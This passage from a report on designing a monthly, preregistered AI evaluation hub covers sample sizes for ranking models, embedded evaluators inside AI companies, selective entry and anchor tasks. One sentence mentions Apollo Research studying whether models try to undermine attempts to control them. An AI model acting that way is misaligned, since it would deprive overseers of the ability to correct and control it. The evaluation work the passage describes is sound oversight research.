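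Before the questions are released, each team registers its exact model version, software, tools and settings. "GPT-4" would be too vague. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks for the full version name, the date of access and limits on text, time and retries, because a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name. For a model with public weights, the team can register a hash of the file, which identifies it exactly. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* describes a 2026 physics test whose software checks the version name after every request and stops if it differs from the registered one. This check would miss a change to the model that left the version name the same.

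The example caps spending at $1,000 per entry per round, or $2 a question. Without a cap, a company could raise its score by running its model hundreds of times on each question, and readers couldn't tell whether a high score came from a better model or from more spending.

Giving every model the same prompt makes comparison simple, but the prompt may suit some models badly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends scoring all models the same way but lets the choice of prompts depend on the purpose of the test. The example therefore has one track in which the hub runs every model with the same simple software and another in which teams use their own.

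The hub runs every entry itself over 48 hours, so teams can't add human answers. It saves each output with a timestamp, publishes a hash of the collection at the deadline, and releases the outputs once the outcomes are known. A closed model still runs on its company's computers, so the hub has to place some trust in the company.

The main measure is the average Brier score over all 500 questions. Before the first round, the hub publishes the scoring code and its rule for declaring one system better than another. The rule must account for the number of comparisons. With twenty equally good entries, about nine or ten of the 190 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, runs every pairwise comparison and corrects all the p-values together, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

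One baseline always gives the share of "yes" answers in earlier rounds, and the other is an open-weight model that the hub keeps the same every month. The hub also pays 20 specialists to answer 100 of the questions without AI help. They answer in the same month as the AI systems, which avoids ForecastBench's problem of comparing new systems with old human forecasts.

If a system crashes or refuses to answer, the hub reruns it once with the same settings. A second failure counts as a forecast of 50%. The hub archives entries with more than 5% of answers missing but does not rank them. If a provider's servers fail, the hub can extend that entry's deadline by a day, provided no outcomes are known yet.

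Each team may enter three systems but must name one beforehand as its main entry, and only that one is ranked. Otherwise a team could enter many systems and advertise the luckiest. The best of ten equally good systems would score about 0.012 better than their average by chance, given 500 questions in groups of ten and the variation assumed in the next calculation. Near-copies of one model would gain less, because they would make mostly the same mistakes.

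The hub publishes provisional scores 30 days after the deadline and final ones at 90 days. During that time anyone can challenge an answer. The hub also checks a random sample of answers, since entrants will mostly challenge those that lower their scores. If someone finds a mistake later, the hub rescores every entry from the saved outputs and keeps both versions of the scores online.

### How many questions does a ranking need?

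Two systems that answer the same questions can be compared question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because both systems tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation. If $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of these differences and $\delta$ is the smallest average difference worth detecting, the number of independent questions needed is

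$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values depend on how often the organisers are willing to be wrong. At the 5% level, they would wrongly declare a difference between equally good systems one time in twenty, which gives 1.96. With 80% power, they would detect a real difference of size $\delta$ four times in five, which gives 0.84. For a difference of 0.01 in Brier score and a standard deviation of 0.15,

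$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.15^2}{0.01^2}=1{,}764$$

The example's questions aren't independent, because ten come from each project. A system that misunderstands a laboratory's equipment may get most of that laboratory's questions wrong. If $m$ is the number of questions in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between their score differences, the requirement grows by a factor called the design effect:

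$$n_{\text{grouped}}=n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]=1{,}764\times(1+9\times 0.2)\approx 4{,}939$$

| Difference in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions in groups of ten | Monthly rounds of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 4,939 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 1,235 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 196 | 549 | just over 1 |
| 0.05 | 71 | 198 | less than 1 |

A monthly ranking could therefore distinguish a good system from a poor one, but not one leading system from another. The margin of error for a difference between two systems in one round would be about 0.022. The hub should probably publish groups of systems it can't tell apart, and reserve numbered ranks for results pooled over many months.

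Pooling, however, is slow. ForecastBench assumed that leading models improve by 0.016 a year. At that rate, a difference of 0.01 equals seven or eight months of progress. The hub would take ten months to detect that difference reliably, and most companies would have replaced the model by then.

Doubling the number of projects would double the information, but doubling the questions per project from ten to 20 would add only about 17%. For the same reason, the specialists should answer two questions from every project. If they answered all ten from only ten projects, the margin of error for comparing them with an AI system would be about 0.049 instead of 0.032.

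The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and it can be much higher in real groups. Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the calculated uncertainty for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing with 13 repeats of each task, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. Repeats of one task should be more alike than ten different questions from one laboratory, so 12.4 is probably too pessimistic for the hub. The hub could measure the correlation in its first few rounds and then adjust the number of questions.

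Running each system several times can also help, because it averages out the randomness in its answers. In a hypothetical example by Miller with 198 questions, ten runs instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But more runs can't make up for too few questions, and ten runs cost ten times as much as one.

The numbers look similar for long tasks that a system either solves or doesn't. If two systems get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the hub would need about 1,700 independent tasks to detect a gap of three percentage points in their success rates, but only about 150 to detect a gap of ten. A hub that runs a few dozen long tasks a month could still detect a large jump in ability.

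### Who already does parts of this?

Preregistration is starting to spread in AI research, mostly among researchers who run experiments on language models. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one such experiment, which tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. The versions used different models, prompts and other choices, and depending on the version, the models showed a strong effect, no effect or the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these results without mentioning the others, so Vaccaro's preregistration template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand.

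Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers publish their whole plan, then run it on the next suitable model released. In one test, they looked for prompts and settings that made models label peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written, although people almost certainly wrote them. In 73.9% of cases where a setup produced this false result on one model, it did not do so on the next. In their other test, about diets, the figure was 72.7%. That test counted a result as false if a model chose the second of two days at least 53 times in 100, which a fair coin would do about 31% of the time. Some of the setups may therefore have failed on the next model only because they had produced the false result on the first by chance.

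Their method stops evaluators from tuning a test to a particular model, but the next model may still have trained on the questions. A hub avoids this by using new questions, though its organisers could still choose a convenient score afterwards. Combining new questions with a registered plan would deal with both problems.

Plans also have to allow for unexpected events, such as a project losing its data. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to deposit a time-stamped plan before collecting data, then explain every departure from it in the final report. The physics test keeps its prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in a public change history, where later edits would be visible.

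Several groups have also proposed standard formats for reporting results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) suggests a short summary to make evaluations easier to reproduce and understand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also covers whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before building it. NAAIMES advises evaluators to calculate statistical power, consider keeping questions private, and record each change to their procedure and its effect on the results. Its guide covers only existing automated tests, so it doesn't explain how to write new tasks every month. The US members' own guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was still a draft early in the year and was open for comments until 31 March.

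NIST's testing programme is probably the closest thing to the example hub. It keeps its test data hidden and posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it. NIST (2026) also plans to show the uncertainty of each score. But in July the programme had only three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover tiny semiconductor devices called quantum dots, human genetics and images of public emergencies, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on other tasks.

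### Access to unreleased models

Companies' strongest models are often not public, so a hub that tested only released models could be months behind. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies. It asks companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees and to let them publish their findings, with redactions only for a limited time and for a few specific reasons. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators' pay must not depend on what they find.

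Current practice has changed quickly but still falls short of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies supply access and computing credits. Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment that followed, though METR had the right to say so and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

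OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

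These teams mainly assess risks, and none has announced a monthly contest. They could still be useful to a hub. An evaluator inside a company could run the hub's questions on an unreleased model and confirm that it was the registered version and that nobody had helped it. The company could hide the model's name until release, but it would have to agree beforehand to publish the score by a fixed date, whatever it was.

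### Delay, selective entry and cost

A score that arrives after a model has been replaced is little help to someone choosing a model. In the example, provisional scores come a month after the deadline, which is tolerable, but detecting small differences takes most of a year. Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and six suitable models from four companies had come out by the time their paper appeared in June. The hub can report large differences promptly and treat the pooled scores as a record of each company's progress, but it can't replace testing before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even tests on a finished model come too late for some dangers, which can arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally.

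Companies will also prefer to enter models they expect to do well. Publishing every entry, as NIST does, stops them from hiding a bad result afterwards, but they can still test models privately first and not enter the ones that do badly. The hub should enter every major public model itself, with or without the company's help. METR has tested models this way, including DeepSeek-R1. The hub couldn't do this for unreleased models, so it would still be hard to tell why a company hadn't entered one.

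A company may withdraw or alter a model before the hub can pool results from enough rounds. The hub can't use saved outputs to tell how a withdrawn model would do on new questions. Open-weight models don't have this problem, as long as the hub keeps the weights and enough hardware to run them.

Expert time would probably be the largest cost. If each question takes three hours to write and check, at $100 an hour, a round costs $150,000, and the 4,939 questions needed to detect a difference of 0.01 cost about $1.5 million. Using experiments that laboratories already pay for should reduce this. The hub could also save money by holding a round only every three months, though results would come more slowly.

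Another idea is to run each model on only some of the questions and predict its results on the rest. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* describes a competition that a Stanford laboratory opened in April 2026 to test this. If it works, evaluations will require less computing, but people will still have to write the questions.

### Secret anchor tasks

New questions may be harder one month and easier the next, so a better average score doesn't necessarily mean that AI has improved. Organisers could repeat some secret questions, called anchor tasks, in every round. If January's best system scores 0.20 on the anchors and July's scores 0.17, the difference can't come from a change in the questions' difficulty.

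Anchors would mainly make trends easier to read. They would also save some writing, and could reveal an unannounced change to a model if its answers shifted more than they usually do between runs. They wouldn't speed up results, stop companies from choosing what to enter, or restore access to a withdrawn model.

With 50 independent anchors and the same variation as before, the margin of error for comparing January's system with July's would be about 0.042, which is too large to detect a year's progress of 0.016 reliably. The hub would need about 690 anchors to do that.

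Repeating questions also brings back much of the contamination risk that a hub is meant to remove. These anchor questions need answers that somebody already knows, and every test of a closed model sends the questions to its company again. A leaked anchor could raise a company's scores for years because, unlike an ordinary question, it stays in use after the round ends. The company could identify the anchors by noticing which questions were repeated.

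The hub could limit the damage from leaked anchors by using each one in only four rounds and replacing a quarter of them every month. It should also compare each system's results on anchors and new questions, because a sudden improvement on the anchors alone may mean they have leaked. With 50 anchors, though, this check would catch only large leaks.

The unchanged open-weight model from the example offers a safer way to measure difficulty. It answers all the new questions every month on the hub's own machines, so it can't leak anything. If it does worse in July than in January, the July questions were probably harder. Using it to compare January's best system with July's would give a margin of error of about 0.031, which is smaller than 50 anchors can give. But as the model ages, it would do worse on new questions even if they were no harder, so newer systems would seem to have improved more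 than they have. ForecastBench stops using old models to estimate difficulty for the same reason. The hub could replace the model every year and run the old and new versions together for a few months, with a small set of anchors as a check on both.
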